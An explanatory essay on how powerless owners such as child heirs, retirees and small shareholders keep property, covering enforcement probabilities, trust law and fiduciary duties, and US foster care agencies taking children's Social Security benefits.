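# How children, retirees and minority shareholders keep property without coercive power

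## Owners who cannot defend what they own

In most countries ownership does not depend on strength. A child can own a house, and so can a man in a coma or a woman of ninety who retired thirty years ago. Someone with a few hundred shares owns a small part of a company whose managers have never heard of him. None of these people could fight off someone determined to take their property, or protect it by threatening to stop work. They are powerless owners, people who hold property but have neither the force nor the valuable labour to defend it.

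Children, retirees and minority shareholders usually keep what they own, but they sometimes lose it to expropriation, in which someone takes their wealth, openly or indirectly, without consent or full payment. Trusts, courts, families, company law and elections all protect these owners by getting someone stronger to act on their behalf.

The question of how people keep property they cannot defend now comes up in writing about AI, because some writers expect most people to live off assets, as retirees do, once machines do nearly all the work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect wages to stop being the main way of distributing income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that even a small amount of capital would then probably pay for a comfortable retirement, though this helps only people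 who get to keep their capital.

### Three owners and the power they have

Three invented people serve as examples. One is a nine-year-old girl whose grandfather left her a house and an investment account. Another is a retired widow with savings of 200,000 and a monthly pension. The third is a man who holds 0.01% of a company worth 1 billion, a stake of 100,000. One family has most of the votes in that company, which makes it a controlling shareholder, meaning an owner with enough votes to direct a company, often with a smaller share of its profits.

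Four kinds of power might help children, retirees and minority shareholders keep their property. Coercive power is the ability to take or keep something by force or the threat of it. Labour leverage is the ability to threaten to stop doing work that others would miss, as a surgeon or a train driver can. The option to leave is the ability to move oneself or one's assets out of a taker's reach. A vote is a formal share in a collective decision, in a national election or at a shareholders' meeting.

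| | Coercive power | Labour leverage | Option to leave | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heir, aged nine | None | None | None; adults decide where she and her money go | None |
| Retired widow | Next to none | None | Can move her savings, but not her pension | Full vote in public elections |
| Holder of 0.01% | None over the company | None over the company | Can sell his shares | At most about one vote in 10,000 |

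Of the three, only the girl has no way to defend her property now, though at eighteen she will be able to ask where the money went. The widow votes, and so do many other pensioners who would lose by the same cut, so her vote protects her more than the shareholder's protects him against a family with a majority. He can sell tomorrow, which would protect him from future surprises but not from the looting that buyers already expect, because they will offer him less for his shares.

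Powerlessness is a matter of degree, and it also depends on the asset. A small shareholder might be a thirty-year-old army officer with plenty of force and skill at his disposal, but neither affects whether he receives his dividend.

### Having a right and being able to enforce it

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models what ownership would look like if only strength counted. It ranks people from strongest to weakest and lets each take anything that a weaker person holds. Using force takes nothing from the stronger person, and in the basic version nobody can form an alliance. Holdings stop changing when no one wants to take what someone weaker has. With ten people and ten houses, the strongest person gets her favourite house, the next strongest gets his favourite of the remaining nine, and so on until the weakest gets the one that is left.

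Piccione and Rubinstein proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Under standard assumptions it is also efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, but efficiency does not protect the weak. The strong are limited only by how much each of them can consume, and without that limit the strongest person would take everything. When people have the same tastes and market prices can support the outcome, a stronger person's holdings are worth at least as much as a weaker person's.

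In reality, people's wealth does not match their power to defend it. A frail widow may own more than the three strong young men next door combined. Something missing from the basic model must explain this, and alliances are an obvious candidate.

The textbook chapter *Economic Property Rights* distinguishes legal rights from economic rights. A legal right is a person's authority under the law to make some choice about a thing. An economic right is the person's ability, in expected terms, to make that choice. The strength of an economic right is therefore a probability, almost always below one, because other people or nature can interfere. For example, someone may have the legal right to walk through Central Park at eleven at night and still meet a robber there. A thief, by contrast, can use stolen goods without having legal title to them.

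On this account, legal rights usually strengthen economic rights but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. An owner's actual control over a thing depends on her own efforts to protect it, other people's attempts to take it, custom, and the police and courts. The nine-year-old does nothing to protect her property, so her control over it depends entirely on what other people do.

The economist Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, objects to calling mere control a right. He argues that control is possession, whereas property needs the backing of a legitimate legal authority. An exchange of property therefore involves at least three parties, the third being the state or some other superior authority. He considers this more than a dispute over words because the economists' usage draws attention away from people's motives for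 obeying the law, which are often moral feeling or respect for authority rather than a calculation of whether breaking it would benefit them. In a reply, Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter*, defended the distinction between legal and economic rights as a tool for describing behaviour, and added that neither kind is ever complete.

Hodgson's account seems to explain better than Barzel's how powerless people come to own anything. A girl who cannot defend herself can own a house only because other people recognise that she owns it. But to judge any particular protection, it is more useful to ask, as Barzel's side does, how likely she is to get the benefit of the house.

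### Four ways to lose property

The most obvious way to lose property is open seizure, as when an uncle moves into a girl's house and refuses to leave, or a government confiscates it. Diversion by a manager is harder to notice because the owner's name stays on the account. For example, whoever runs the girl's investments might pay himself inflated fees out of them or lend the money to his own firm on easy terms.

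Dilution reduces an owner's fraction of a whole by giving others new claims on it. Suppose the company has a million shares worth 1,000 each, and the small shareholder owns 100 of them. The board then sells another million shares to the controlling family at 500 each. The company is now worth 1.5 billion, or 750 per share, so the small shareholder's stake falls from 100,000 to 75,000. If the family had paid 1,000 per share, his fraction would still have halved, but his stake would have remained worth 100,000. His loss comes from the low price of the new shares, so somebody has to check that price.

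Owners can lose real value without any change in what anyone holds. If the widow's savings earn 2% a year while prices rise by 5%, then after ten years her 200,000, with all the interest left in, buys what about 150,000 buys today. Whether this is expropriation depends on the cause. It is not if bad harvests push up food prices, but it arguably is if a rule holds interest rates down so that the government can borrow cheaply.

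### The enforcement chain

These losses can be undone only if someone notices the loss, someone complains, someone decides the matter, and someone compels the taker to comply. "Enforcement chain" is this report's label for the sequence, not an established term in law or economics.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the start of a dispute into naming (realising that one has been injured), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). In one of the paper's examples, shipyard workers took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped accepting this as normal. According to Felstiner and colleagues, only a small fraction of injuries turn into disputes, and most of the rest drop out at the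 early stages, long before they reach a court.

The injured person does the naming, blaming and claiming. The enforcement chain does not specify who takes each step, because a nine-year-old will probably take none of them. It also continues past the claim, until whoever took the money returns it.

Some arithmetic shows why all four steps matter. Suppose a taker gains 100 and keeps it if the chain fails. If the chain succeeds, the taker returns the 100 and pays another 100 as a penalty. Write p for the probability that the chain succeeds. The taker's expected gain is then

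100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p,

which is positive whenever p is below one half. If the steps are independent, p is the product of their four probabilities. The figures below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much.

| Notice | Complaint | Decision | Compulsion | Chance the chain succeeds | Taker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 | +18 |
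| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | −31 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | +27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.52 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +100 |

Taking property pays even when each of the four steps protecting it works 80% of the time, though not when each works 90% of the time. The break-even point is about 84% per step, so a fairly small decline in the quality of institutions can make theft profitable. A single weak step can have the same effect. If three steps each work 90% of the time, taking pays once the fourth works less than about 69% of the time. If one step fails outright, the taker keeps everything, however good the other three are.

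Perfect courts and bailiffs do not protect an owner whose losses mostly go unnoticed. In the fourth row, the taker still expects to gain 50 despite them, whereas in the fifth row ordinary courts are just about enough because people notice their losses and complain. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that reforms such as small claims courts and legal aid mainly help people who have already got as far as a dispute, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

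Protection tends to fail at a different stage for each of the four kinds of loss. Everyone can see an open seizure, but it is hard to force the taker to return the property, above all when the taker commands the police. Diversion usually continues because nobody looks at the accounts. Dilution is often hard to judge, since the board approved the share sale in proper form and a judge would have to work out what the shares were really worth. The widow can see that prices are rising, but usually no court would treat low interest on her savings as theft, so her remedy, if she has one, is her vote.

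Heavier penalties can make up for a chain that sometimes fails, within limits. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only where the injurer has a real chance of escaping liability. In the example, if the chain succeeds 41% of the time, the taker must face a total bill of more than 244, compared with 200 under the original rule. The bill has to exceed 1,000 if the chain succeeds 10% of the time, and no penalty is large enough if it never succeeds. A guardian who has already spent the child's money is unlikely to be able to pay even the 1,000.

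This analysis assumes a taker without scruples, so Hodgson's point about motive applies. Many guardians would not steal from a child whatever the odds. But with the chain at 0.41, the girl depends on having such a guardian.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent and that the owner gets only one try. Political scientists have argued over the same assumptions about government programmes. In *Implementation*, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky treated a programme as a series of approvals and multiplied the odds. According to Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989), the result made the success of any federal programme look like a paradox. Bowen (1982) had replied to Pressman and Wildavsky that the odds improve markedly with persistence and with tactics that link the approvals.

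Persistence helps owners too. If an attempt at enforcement succeeds with probability 0.41, allowing a second, independent attempt raises the overall chance of success to 0.65, and taking the property is no longer worthwhile. But the girl cannot make the second attempt herself, so someone else has to make it for her.

When the steps all depend on the same person, enforcement succeeds more often on average, but some children have no protection. Suppose eight heirs in ten have an aunt who reads the statements, complains and sees the matter through, while the other two have nobody. Each step then works for 80% of children, and so does the whole chain, compared with 41% if the steps succeeded independently. A thief who picked a child at random would expect to lose. But guardians and relatives generally know which children have such an aunt, and the chance of enforcement for a child without one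 is zero.

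## How a trust protects someone who cannot act

A nine-year-old who owns a house outright cannot sell it, rent it out or insure it herself, so an adult has to do these things for her. Her grandfather can choose that adult in advance, and set conditions, by leaving the house in trust. In a trust, one party holds legal title to assets and must manage them for another. Here the grandfather is the settlor, who sets up the trust, the adult he chooses is the trustee, who manages it, and the girl is the beneficiary.

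Suppose the grandfather's will leaves a house worth 500,000 and investments worth 600,000 to an old friend, an accountant, as trustee for the girl until she is twenty-five. The executor transfers both to the accountant, whose name goes on the land register and the investment account. He can sell, let and reinvest, and tenants and banks deal with him as the owner. But the benefit of the property belongs to the girl. He collects the rent, pays her school fees if the will allows it, invests what is left and draws up accounts each year. When she turns twenty-five, he must hand over the capital to her, and the trust ends.

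English landowners made arrangements like this as early as the thirteenth century, as Leslie (2005) recounts in *Trusting Trustees*. An owner gave land to a friend, who promised to pass it on later to someone the owner had chosen. The ordinary courts would not enforce the promise, so the intended recipient had to rely on the friend's honesty. In the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries, disappointed beneficiaries began complaining to the Chancellor, a royal official who could order a man to do what his conscience required. By the middle of the fifteenth century, he granted such orders routinely. Landowners had by then used the device for a century or more without court enforcement, so presumably many friends kept their word.

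### What the trustee owes the girl

The accountant is now bound by fiduciary duties as well as by conscience. These are legal duties to manage another person's affairs loyally and carefully, and guardians of adults owe similar ones. Most American states have enacted some version of the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that sets out trustees' duties.

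The duty of loyalty requires a trustee to run the trust solely in the interests of its beneficiaries, though he may take a reasonable fee. If he invests a girl's trust money in his brother's restaurant, the Uniform Trust Code presumes that a conflict of interest affected the deal, and the girl can undo it unless he proves otherwise.

Prudence concerns how well the trustee manages the property. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) describes the standard as what a reasonable or prudent person would do in like circumstances or, if the trustee has special skills, what someone with those skills would do. An accountant therefore has less excuse than a retired teacher for missing an error in the books. The standard applies to the trustee's conduct and not just to the result. A diversified portfolio may lose a fifth of its value in a crash without any breach. Putting all 600,000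 into one small company would usually be imprudent, even in a year when the company did well.

Impartiality matters when a trust has more than one beneficiary. If the grandfather had left the income to his widow for life and the capital to the girl, high-interest bonds would favour the widow, while shares in growing companies would favour the girl. The trustee would have to give due weight to both their interests.

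The trustee must also keep proper records, hold the trust's property separately from his own, and report on it. The accounts are often the only place where a relative could notice that the rent had stopped arriving.

### Keeping the fund away from the trustee's creditors

Suppose the accountant's business fails. He has 200,000 of his own and owes 800,000 to a bank and suppliers. The trust's 600,000 of investments are also in his name. Under the Code, his personal creditors cannot take trust property, even if he is bankrupt. They share his 200,000 and recover a quarter of what he owes them. The girl keeps her 600,000, and a new trustee takes over.

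She would do much worse if the accountant had only promised by contract to pay her 600,000 one day, because she would then be one more creditor. Assets of 800,000 would have to cover claims of 1.4 million, so each creditor would recover about 57%, and she would get roughly 343,000.

Hansmann and Mattei (1998) argued in *The Functions of Trust Law* that this effect on outsiders is trust law's main contribution. A settlor and a trustee can write a contract covering almost everything the trustee owes, including loyalty and care. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and the accountant's bank is not one of them. To get the same protection by contract, he would have to ask every present and future lender and supplier to give up any claim on the girl's fund, and missing even one would expose it. Trust law applies the exclusion to all of them at once. Leslie, who disagrees with Hansmann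 and Mattei about the duties, quotes their view that the trust's "property-like aspects" are its principal contribution.

The argument seems right for a powerless owner, partly because this protection requires so little of her. She does not have to watch the accountant's other debts or bargain with his bank. Somebody does have to show which assets are hers, so the duty to keep them separate from the accountant's own matters. Separation prevents the bank from taking the fund, but it does not stop the accountant from taking it himself.

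### When the trustee buys the house

Suppose the accountant sells the trust's house, which is worth 500,000, to himself for 400,000. The trust now holds 400,000 in cash instead of the house, so the girl has lost 100,000.

Under the Code she can have the sale undone because the trustee bought trust property for himself. His good faith and the fairness of the price are irrelevant, so she could undo the sale even if he had paid the full 500,000. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. The main exceptions are sales that the trust's terms authorised, that a court approved, or that the beneficiary validly accepted, and claims brought too late.

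An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges strike such deals down "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud" (quoted in Langbein 2005, *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*). The accountant decided when to sell, who valued the house and which other buyers heard about it. Someone acting for the girl ten years later would struggle to prove that a stranger would have paid more. Under the rule, nobody has to prove this, so the decision, the third step of the enforcement chain, is much more reliable.

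What she should ask for depends on what has happened to the house since. The table ignores rent, interest and legal costs.

| The house since the sale | Her best remedy | Gain to the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee still owns it, worth 500,000 | Undo the sale and return his 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Trustee still owns it, worth 650,000 | Undo the sale and return his 400,000 | 250,000 |
| Trustee still owns it, worth 350,000 | Let the sale stand and claim the underpayment | 100,000 |
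| Trustee resold it for 650,000 to a buyer who knew nothing of the breach | Claim his profit | 250,000 |
| He resold it in the same way and bought shares, now worth 800,000 | Claim the shares, less the 400,000 he paid | 400,000 |

In the last two cases the innocent buyer keeps the house. The claim to the shares relies on tracing, in which a court follows the value of the trust's property from one asset into the next. Tracing matters most when the trustee is insolvent, because the traced shares count as trust property and his creditors cannot take them. If the beneficiary had only a claim for money, it would rank equally with the bank's.

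A court can also cut the accountant's fees, suspend him, remove him or order him to produce accounts. Under the Code, a trustee who commits a breach owes either the sum that puts the trust back where it would have been or the profit he made, whichever is larger. The Illinois General Assembly's section on the *Duty of loyalty* similarly requires a trustee to give up any profit from a deal that the beneficiary voids.

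Because the girl can choose whether to undo the sale, the trustee carries the risk of a falling price and gives up the benefit of a rising one. Say that when he buys the house for 400,000, it is equally likely to end up worth 650,000 or 350,000. If nobody ever challenges him, he makes 250,000 or loses 50,000, an average gain of 100,000. If somebody does, he ends up with nothing in the good case. In the bad case he loses 50,000 on the house and pays the 100,000 he should have paid at the start. That averages out at a loss of 75,000. With p as the probability of a successful challenge, his expected gain is

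100,000(1 − p) − 75,000p = 100,000 − 175,000p,

which is positive until p reaches about 57%. A real trustee might also lose his fees, his professional licence or his liberty, so a lower chance of a challenge would probably deter him.

### Who acts for the child

The girl cannot hire a lawyer, and her grandfather could not have sued on her behalf even if he had set up the trust during his lifetime. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, notes that under traditional doctrine a settlor cannot enforce the trust's terms.

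Under the Code, a parent may represent a child who has no court-appointed guardian or conservator. Another beneficiary may represent the child if their interests in the matter are substantially identical, as when an adult brother has the same share in the same fund. A court may appoint a representative if nobody else is available or if the available person might not do the job properly. A parent or co-beneficiary with a conflict of interest in the matter cannot act, so a father who is the trustee cannot represent his daughter in a complaint about his own conduct.

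Representation can also harm the child, because the representative can give up her rights. If her father, properly informed, approves the sale of the house, his consent ordinarily binds her. She can also lose rights through his inaction. Under the Code, the time limit for suing is one year from a report that adequately disclosed the possible claim, even if the report went only to her representative. If the accountant discloses the sale plainly and her father ignores the letter, she could lose her claim before she turns eleven. Without such a report, the limit is five years from the earliest of the trustee's departure, the end of her interest and the end of the trust, so a trustee who hides the sale does not get the shorter limit.

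The standard for a representative can be low. The first *Restatement of Property*, a 1936 summary of American law that the Code's drafters cite, treated a co-beneficiary's inactivity or lack of skill as relevant only if it showed hostility to the person represented. The Code leaves judges to decide whether a representative is adequate. It also lets a court-appointed representative consider the general benefit to living members of the child's family, whose wishes may differ from hers. A Kansas committee adapting the text proposed letting the trustee, as well as the court, pick this representative. Under that proposal, the accountant could have chosen the person who would consent for the girl to his own purchase.

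Suing is also expensive, so Leslie expects beneficiaries to do it only in the fairly rare cases where they can clearly prove wrongdoing and stand to recover a lot. A 100,000 loss on a house may be worth suing over, but an extra 2,000 a year in fees probably isn't, even though it adds up to 32,000 over sixteen years. Litigation is easier for the trustee, who can usually charge the trust for his legal costs if he wins.

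### How often anyone finds out

Courts do not routinely inspect private trusts. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB385* (2021), which adopted the Uniform Trust Code, gives the parties ready access to a judge if a dispute arises or they want supervision. When the beneficiary is a child, whichever adults are around must notice a problem and complain.

There is little evidence on how often those adults discover a breach. Leslie argues that beneficiaries monitor trustees poorly because many are children or people whose financial judgement the settlor already doubted, and because they tend to assume that the trustee is on their side. This is plausible, but Leslie reasons from incentives and court decisions and gives no detection rate. Court decisions could not supply one, since they leave out unnoticed breaches and the many disputes that families settle in private.

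The decisions show that a breach can continue for years even when the trustee sends its reports on time. *In re Anneke*, a 1949 Minnesota case that Leslie describes, concerned a trust that a father had created for his daughter. For more than twenty years, the trust company bought bonds at slightly below face value, sold them to the trust at face value and kept the difference. The father received a report on the investments twice a year, and his agent often approved the purchases, but the company never made it clear that the seller, a corporation with a different name, was essentially its own. The beneficiaries objected about 22 years after the trust began, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an order making the trustee pay for the losses.

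This single case doesn't show how common such conduct is. It is still discouraging, because the man reading the reports was an adult with a lawyer. A parent reading similar reports on behalf of a nine-year-old would have had no better chance of spotting the problem.

### Why the law relies on deterrence

Sitkoff offers the best-known economic account of why trust law takes this form. His account is based on agency costs, the losses that arise when someone has discretion over another person's affairs and is hard to observe. In a company, the main source of these costs is that managers may neglect shareholders. A trust has two main sources, because the accountant may ignore what the grandfather wanted or neglect the girl. Sitkoff argues that the law should minimize these costs while respecting the settlor's original instructions, and that traditional trust law already does so.

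Sitkoff's later chapter explains why the obvious alternatives to fiduciary duty work poorly. The grandfather cannot write instructions for every event of the next sixteen years. He could forbid the accountant to sell anything, but then nobody could sell a failing investment. Payment by results helps only partly. An estate agent on a 5% commission earns 50 by raising the price of a house by 1,000, so he will not put in an extra 100 worth of effort to do it, though the owner would gladly have paid for that effort. The law therefore lets the trustee act as he sees fit, but it also lets the person he serves examine his decisions afterwards, and he is liable if he behaved badly.

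If Sitkoff is right that fiduciary duty works mainly by deterrence, the girl's protection depends largely on her father's willingness to read the accounts.

Tritt (2011), in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, objects that the theory turns a personal and often emotional arrangement into a business relationship. Settlors want things other than wealth for their heirs. Max Feinberg disinherited any descendant who married outside the Jewish faith, unless the spouse converted within a year, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the condition in 2009. An environmentalist might knowingly accept a lower return by ordering her trustee to invest only in green companies. Tritt thinks an economic analysis could override both wishes. He adds that it is unclear whether the trustee is the agent of the settlor, the beneficiaries or the trust itself, and that the theory overstates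 the danger trustees pose by leaving out personal trust and social norms.

The two examples don't seem to count against Sitkoff's own version, which puts the settlor's instructions first and so would normally uphold both the marriage condition and the green portfolio. They are stronger objections to a cruder theory that only maximises the beneficiaries' wealth, and Tritt does say that he is criticising more than Sitkoff's article. The point about norms is harder to answer. Like Hodgson's point about motives, it matters most where nobody is checking the accountant.

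### Whether trust terms may weaken the duties

Most of the Code's rules are defaults, which apply unless the trust document says otherwise. The settlor cannot override a few rules, including the trustee's duty to act in good faith and some of his duties to keep beneficiaries informed. Langbein regards fiduciary duties as largely default rules, as do Hansmann and Mattei. Since the money is his, a grandfather may release the friend he appoints as trustee from liability for honest mistakes. He might do so because nobody would take the job otherwise.

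Leslie argues that this borrows too much from company law. Some scholars would let companies opt out of fiduciary duties because they think markets discipline managers anyway. Bad terms lower the share price, poor performance attracts a takeover, and unhappy shareholders sell. But a trust has no share price, nobody can take it over, and the girl has no practical way to sell her interest and leave.

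We also can't assume that the settlor made an informed choice. Professional trustees often supply the trust document, and a customer who chooses a trustee for its reputation may not look for a clause excusing it from liability for carelessness. His lawyer may depend on the same firm for referrals. Even a settlor who understands the clause can't foresee how it will operate decades after his death. Leslie also worries that if trustees come to see loyalty as optional, more of them will test its limits, and some of the harm will fall on families who never agreed to a waiver.

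Leslie would enforce narrow waivers and resist broad ones. The grandfather could authorise his friend to buy the house at an independent valuation, because he would know exactly what he was permitting. A clause excusing a bank from liability for negligence in general would usually fail. She is more willing to accept such clauses for trustees who are relatives or friends, because they rarely draft the document and know no more about trust law than the settlor does.

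Langbein would loosen the duty of loyalty in another way, by letting a trustee defend a conflicted deal if he can prove that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. He points out that the flat ban on such deals dates from a time when the courts handling trusts were bad at establishing facts, that trustees now keep better records, and that the ban sometimes blocks a sale that would have helped the beneficiary. These reasons are good when a competent adult is watching the trustee, but weaker for a child, whose representative would have to contest a valuation using records the trustee had kept. As Langbein notes, an honest trustee can already avoid the ban by asking a court to approve the deal in advance. That takes time and money, but someone other than the accountant then checks the price before the house is sold.

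Leslie's argument seems stronger for beneficiaries who cannot act, though practice has been moving the other way. Greenleaf Trust's *Whats Happened to Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports a warning by conference speaker Carol Harrington about South Dakota, which has rewritten its laws to attract trust business. She said a settlor there might be able to eliminate every fiduciary duty if the law lets him remove even the requirement of good faith. In the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, a speaker describes seeing more arbitration and no-contest clauses. No-contest clauses typically provide that a beneficiary who brings a challenge loses her gift, so a daughter might lose her inheritance if her father challenges the accountant and cannot prove his suspicion.

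## Children and wards whose money the state manages

When a private trustee cheats a child, a parent can sue in a court that has no stake in the child's money. Children in American foster care have less protection. The state has custody of them and often manages their money too, and it saves its own money when it spends theirs on their care.

About one in ten foster children is entitled to Social Security benefits, according to Michigan Public's *State Foster Care Agencies Take Millions Of Dollars Owed To Children* (2021), an investigation by NPR and The Marshall Project. Survivor benefits go to children whose dead parents paid Social Security taxes, and Supplemental Security Income goes to poor children with disabilities. Under federal law, the money is the child's property.

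### How a child's benefit pays the state's bill

The Social Security Administration pays a child's benefits to a representative payee, a person or agency it appoints to spend the money on the child's behalf. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *State of Alaska, Department of Family & Community Services v. Z.C.* (2025), Alaska's Office of Children's Services checked federal data for children who already had benefits and filed claims for others who seemed eligible. It always applied to become the payee, even if the child already had one.

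When choosing a payee to manage a child's benefits, Social Security staff are supposed to prefer parents, then relatives and close friends, and agencies last. But the foster care agency is the payee for at least 80% of eligible foster youth, according to *Foster Care or Foster Con?* (2024) by Delgado, Weichel and colleagues, who campaign against the practice.

Once appointed, the Alaskan office spent each child's benefit on food, shelter and other basic needs, and the state paid any remaining cost. For example, if a month of foster care cost $1,500 and the benefit was $1,100, the state would pay $400. Michigan Public's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* reports that the average survivor's payment is about $1,100.

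| Foster child | Monthly benefit | State pays towards care | Left for the child's other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Benefit, with an aunt as payee | 1,100 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Benefit, with the agency as payee | 1,100 | 400 | 0 |

When the agency is the payee, an orphan gets the same care as a child who has no benefit, and the state saves 1,100 a month, or 39,600 over three years. Mencarini (2026), in *Michigan under pressure to end ‘orphan tax’ on benefits for foster youth*, reports that Justin Kasieta, who entered foster care in Michigan after his father died, lost about $18,000 in three years.

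Private trustees face a stricter rule. Unless the person who created the trust expressly says otherwise, the Uniform Trust Code bars a trustee from using discretionary payments to meet a duty of support that he personally owes. For example, a father who is his daughter's trustee ordinarily cannot use such payments to cover support he already owes her.

In fiscal 2019, Alaska's office received and spent almost $1.8 million belonging to 140 children, or nearly $13,000 each. The state produced a sample of 50 accounts in court, and none had money left at the end of any month. A survey by the research group Child Trends found that agencies nationwide collected more than $165 million in 2018, though the true figure is probably higher. The Congressional Research Service (2007) estimated that 30,000 foster children were receiving benefits.

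Survivor benefits seem to be a small part of this. Alex Adams, the federal official in charge of child welfare, puts them at about $34 million nationwide, enough to pay 2,600 children the average benefit for a year. Most of the rest is presumably disability benefits, though the two totals come from different years and were calculated differently.

### Why the child seldom finds out

The Social Security Administration must give written notice when it appoints a payee, but if the beneficiary is a child, it sends the notice to her legal guardian or representative. In Alaska, the state agency was both guardian and payee, so it received the notice of its own appointment. It told nobody else, including the child, her parents and the judge overseeing her case.

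Tristen Hunter, who grew up in foster care in Juneau, was 16 when a social worker happened to mention that the state had been taking his survivor benefits for years. Kathy Stolz-Silvis learned that the same had happened to her when she read the press investigation, almost 45 years after her time in foster care in Pennsylvania (The Marshall Project, 2022).

At least ten states hired companies to help them obtain children's benefits. In a 2012 report to Florida, one company, Public Consulting Group, discussed using data mining to "target" and "score" children. Federal reviewers visited agencies about every four years, but Social Security's inspector general found in at least four reports that this oversight was inconsistent.

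### What the courts allowed

Danny Keffeler's guardian sued Washington State over the practice and won in the state's courts, which relied on a federal law protecting Social Security benefits from creditors. The trial judge also found that the state had not given children and their guardians enough notice (Washington Supreme Court, 2004).

In *Washington State Dept. of Social and Health Servs. v. Guardianship Estate of Keffeler* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result. The justices held that when the state spent the benefits on the children's current maintenance, it was not seizing them as a creditor would. They also accepted the federal view that a payee serves a child by meeting her basic needs and does not have to build up savings for her. The federal government, which appoints the payees, had supported Washington, as had 39 state attorneys general, who warned that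 a loss could cost states billions.

*Keffeler* did not settle whether agencies must tell children about the money, or whether charging only orphaned and disabled foster children for their care denies them equal protection. A group of Alaskan foster children raised both questions in a 2014 lawsuit. KTOO (2017) reported that the trial judge, William Morse, told the state's lawyer, "It seems like you are trying to take money from a child."

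Morse ordered the agency to notify the children. Five months later it had not started, so he ordered it again. The Social Security Administration then objected that the notices would disclose its data, so Morse settled on a general notice for every child entering state custody. The notice had to explain that the agency would apply to be payee, that the child or someone acting for her could propose another person, and how the choice would affect her finances.

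The Alaska Supreme Court upheld this order on 28 March 2025. It refused to order repayment because the spending was lawful and, in its view, federal law prevents state courts from redirecting the benefits. It rejected the equal protection claim on similar grounds. Z.C., the young woman who represented the class, had lost $4,445 in benefits to the cost of her care, and Morse had awarded each class member $30.

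Two of the five justices would have given the children even less, arguing that no existing rule entitled the children to be told, so the state had taken nothing the constitution protects. Justice Carney joined the majority reluctantly, noting that Alaska already holds foster children's annual dividends from its Permanent Fund in trust for them.

After almost eleven years, the suit had made the loss easier to notice, but the children still had no court that could stop it. By then, the original plaintiff and Z.C. had both grown too old for foster care.

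### The case for using the money

Defenders of the practice point out that the money pays for the child's care. In an article described by Carolina Journal, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Naomi Schaefer Riley cite the unanimous *Keffeler* decision and deny that states are stealing. They warn that if agencies cannot be payees, the money may go to the parents whose behaviour led to the child's removal. Agencies also claim benefits that nobody else had applied for, and some might stop screening children for eligibility if they gained nothing from it. To guard against this, a 2021 federal bill included a requirement that screening continue.

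The risk of fraud by parents is a good reason to let an agency be the payee for a child's benefit, but the agency can hold the money without spending it on its own costs. The argument that the benefit is meant for the child's maintenance is stronger, since a poor widow would also spend her child's survivor benefit on food and rent. But the state owes every foster child free care, so the orphan pays 1,100 a month for what a foster child without a benefit gets free. That seems the right comparison, and it makes the practice a form of expropriation, even if it is lawful.

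Gregory Wallace, a law professor, sees nothing wrong with spending a child's benefits on that child's own maintenance. But he wants states to release audits showing that they do not also spend the money on overheads or on other children. Without such records, outsiders have to trust the agency's own account.

According to the University of San Diego's *Recent State Reform Efforts*, the head of Hawaii's human services department told lawmakers in 2023 that it had stopped intercepting the payments, and asked for $500,000 to replace them. Hawaii News Now found that the department was still taking the money. The department then said the testimony was incorrect and that it had only begun discussing how to stop.

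### How far the reform has got

Members of Congress introduced bills to ban the practice in 2007, 2016, 2018 and 2022, but none passed. The 2021 press investigation had more effect. When Adams was running Idaho's health and welfare department, a colleague sent him an article about the practice. He doubted it was happening in Idaho until his staff confirmed it, and then he ended it there.

After Adams moved to Washington, his agency, the Administration for Children and Families, wrote to 39 governors on 11 December 2025, urging them to stop diverting foster children's survivor benefits. Only 11 states had already stopped (*ACF Notifies 39 Governors*, 2025). The federal health department counted 41 by 16 November 2026 (HHS, 2026). WCBM's *Federal officials urge Maryland to stop diverting foster children's survivor benefits* (2026) lists the other nine as Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Maryland,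 Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania, Texas and Wisconsin.

The count of nine is generous because it includes states that have "substantially reformed" the practice without ending it. It excludes Michigan, where a law that took effect in October conserves only part of the money. It also excludes West Virginia, which will not stop the practice until 1 January 2027 (Peterson, 2026, *West Virginia will stop intercepting survivors’ benefits from foster kids*). The University of San Diego's list, which also covers disability benefits, has only 13 jurisdictions conserving all of a child's Social Security benefits.

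Survivor benefits were easier to give up than disability payments. By the federal estimate, survivor benefits equal 0.22% of child welfare budgets. Disability payments are probably worth more in total, and a child who saves more than $2,000 of them can lose her eligibility unless the money goes into an exempt account. Adams has not committed to addressing the disability payments.

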